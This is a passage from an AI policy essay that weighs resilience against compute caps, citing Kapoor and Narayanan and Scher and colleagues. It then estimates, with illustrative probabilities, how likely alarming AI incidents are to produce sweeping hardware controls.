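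Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restrictions on AI will not hold. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are widely known, and by their estimate open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open models, then on access to closed ones, and perhaps on where researchers could travel.

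They would prefer to spend the effort on resilience, meaning withstanding and recovering from attacks from any source. For example, hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find their own security flaws, and DNA suppliers could screen orders better. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders.

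The concentration of chipmaking, which Barnett also stresses, partly answers the point about uranium. It creates a physical bottleneck for training new frontier models, though not for copying a model that is already public. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right about misuse of open models, but their argument is weaker against a limit on the next large training run. They warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could make any such limit useless, and better algorithms are already making training cheaper.

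Scher and colleagues think resilience is worthwhile but not enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a dangerous period before hospitals and utilities repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will be rough, so the two sides disagree partly about how bad that period would be. Kapoor and Narayanan also write mainly about people who misuse AI, whereas Scher and colleagues worry most about AI that nobody controls. Better security at hospitals would help much less against a superintelligent system than against human attackers.

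A compute cap also looks less extraordinary after some incidents than after others. If a criminal misused an open model and the president responded by capping everyone's training runs under emergency powers, the measure would have all three features. If a lab lost control of a model during training and Congress then passed a law requiring licenses for large runs, the burden would fall on the kind of company that caused the problem, and the law would have gone through the normal process. The one remaining objection would be that the government was acting before clear harm.

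Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments may choose extraordinary measures anyway. Resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can sometimes restrict a few companies. Restrictions also feel fair because they burden the companies that create the risk. This explanation supports the prediction, although the presidential powers used in 2026 covered exports and finished models, not domestic training.

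### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose an alarming incident has a 50% chance of holding officials' attention. If it does, there is a 40% chance that people blame AI development in general and not one company or criminal. The chance that the favored remedy then targets hardware is 20%, the chance of enactment is 30%, and the chance that the enacted rule is broad is 50%. These figures are only illustrative. Together they give

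0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.006,

or 0.6% per incident. Over 50 independent incidents, the chance of at least one sweeping control is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26%.

The result depends heavily on which incidents count. A 50% chance of attention is reasonable for something like the Hugging Face break-in, but 4% would be more realistic for an ordinary incident. With that figure, the overall chance across 50 incidents would be about 2%.

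The same incident can also make one step more likely and another less likely. If a foreign group used smuggled chips, the chance of a hardware remedy might rise from 20% to 80%, but the chance that the rule restricted most domestic developers might fall from 50% to 2%. With the other figures unchanged, the overall chance would be about 0.1%, lower than before, even though this incident gives the clearest reason for a hardware rule.

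Incidents that share an obstacle are not independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that something like a presidential veto blocks every attempt, and a 10% chance that nothing does, in which case each incident has a 6% chance of success. The average is still 0.6% per incident, but the chance of at least one success in 50 incidents is about 10%, compared with 26% if they were independent.

Alternatively, each incident may make the next one more effective, as in the friction model. If the chance of success starts at 0.6% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each incident, it is only about 1.6% at the fiftieth, but the chance of at least one success across all fifty rises to 42%.

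These two situations would look the same to observers for a long time. Suppose 20 alarming incidents have passed without a sweeping control. The chance that at least one of the next 30 leads to one is about 3% if a common obstacle is the likely reason, and about 32% if pressure has been building instead.
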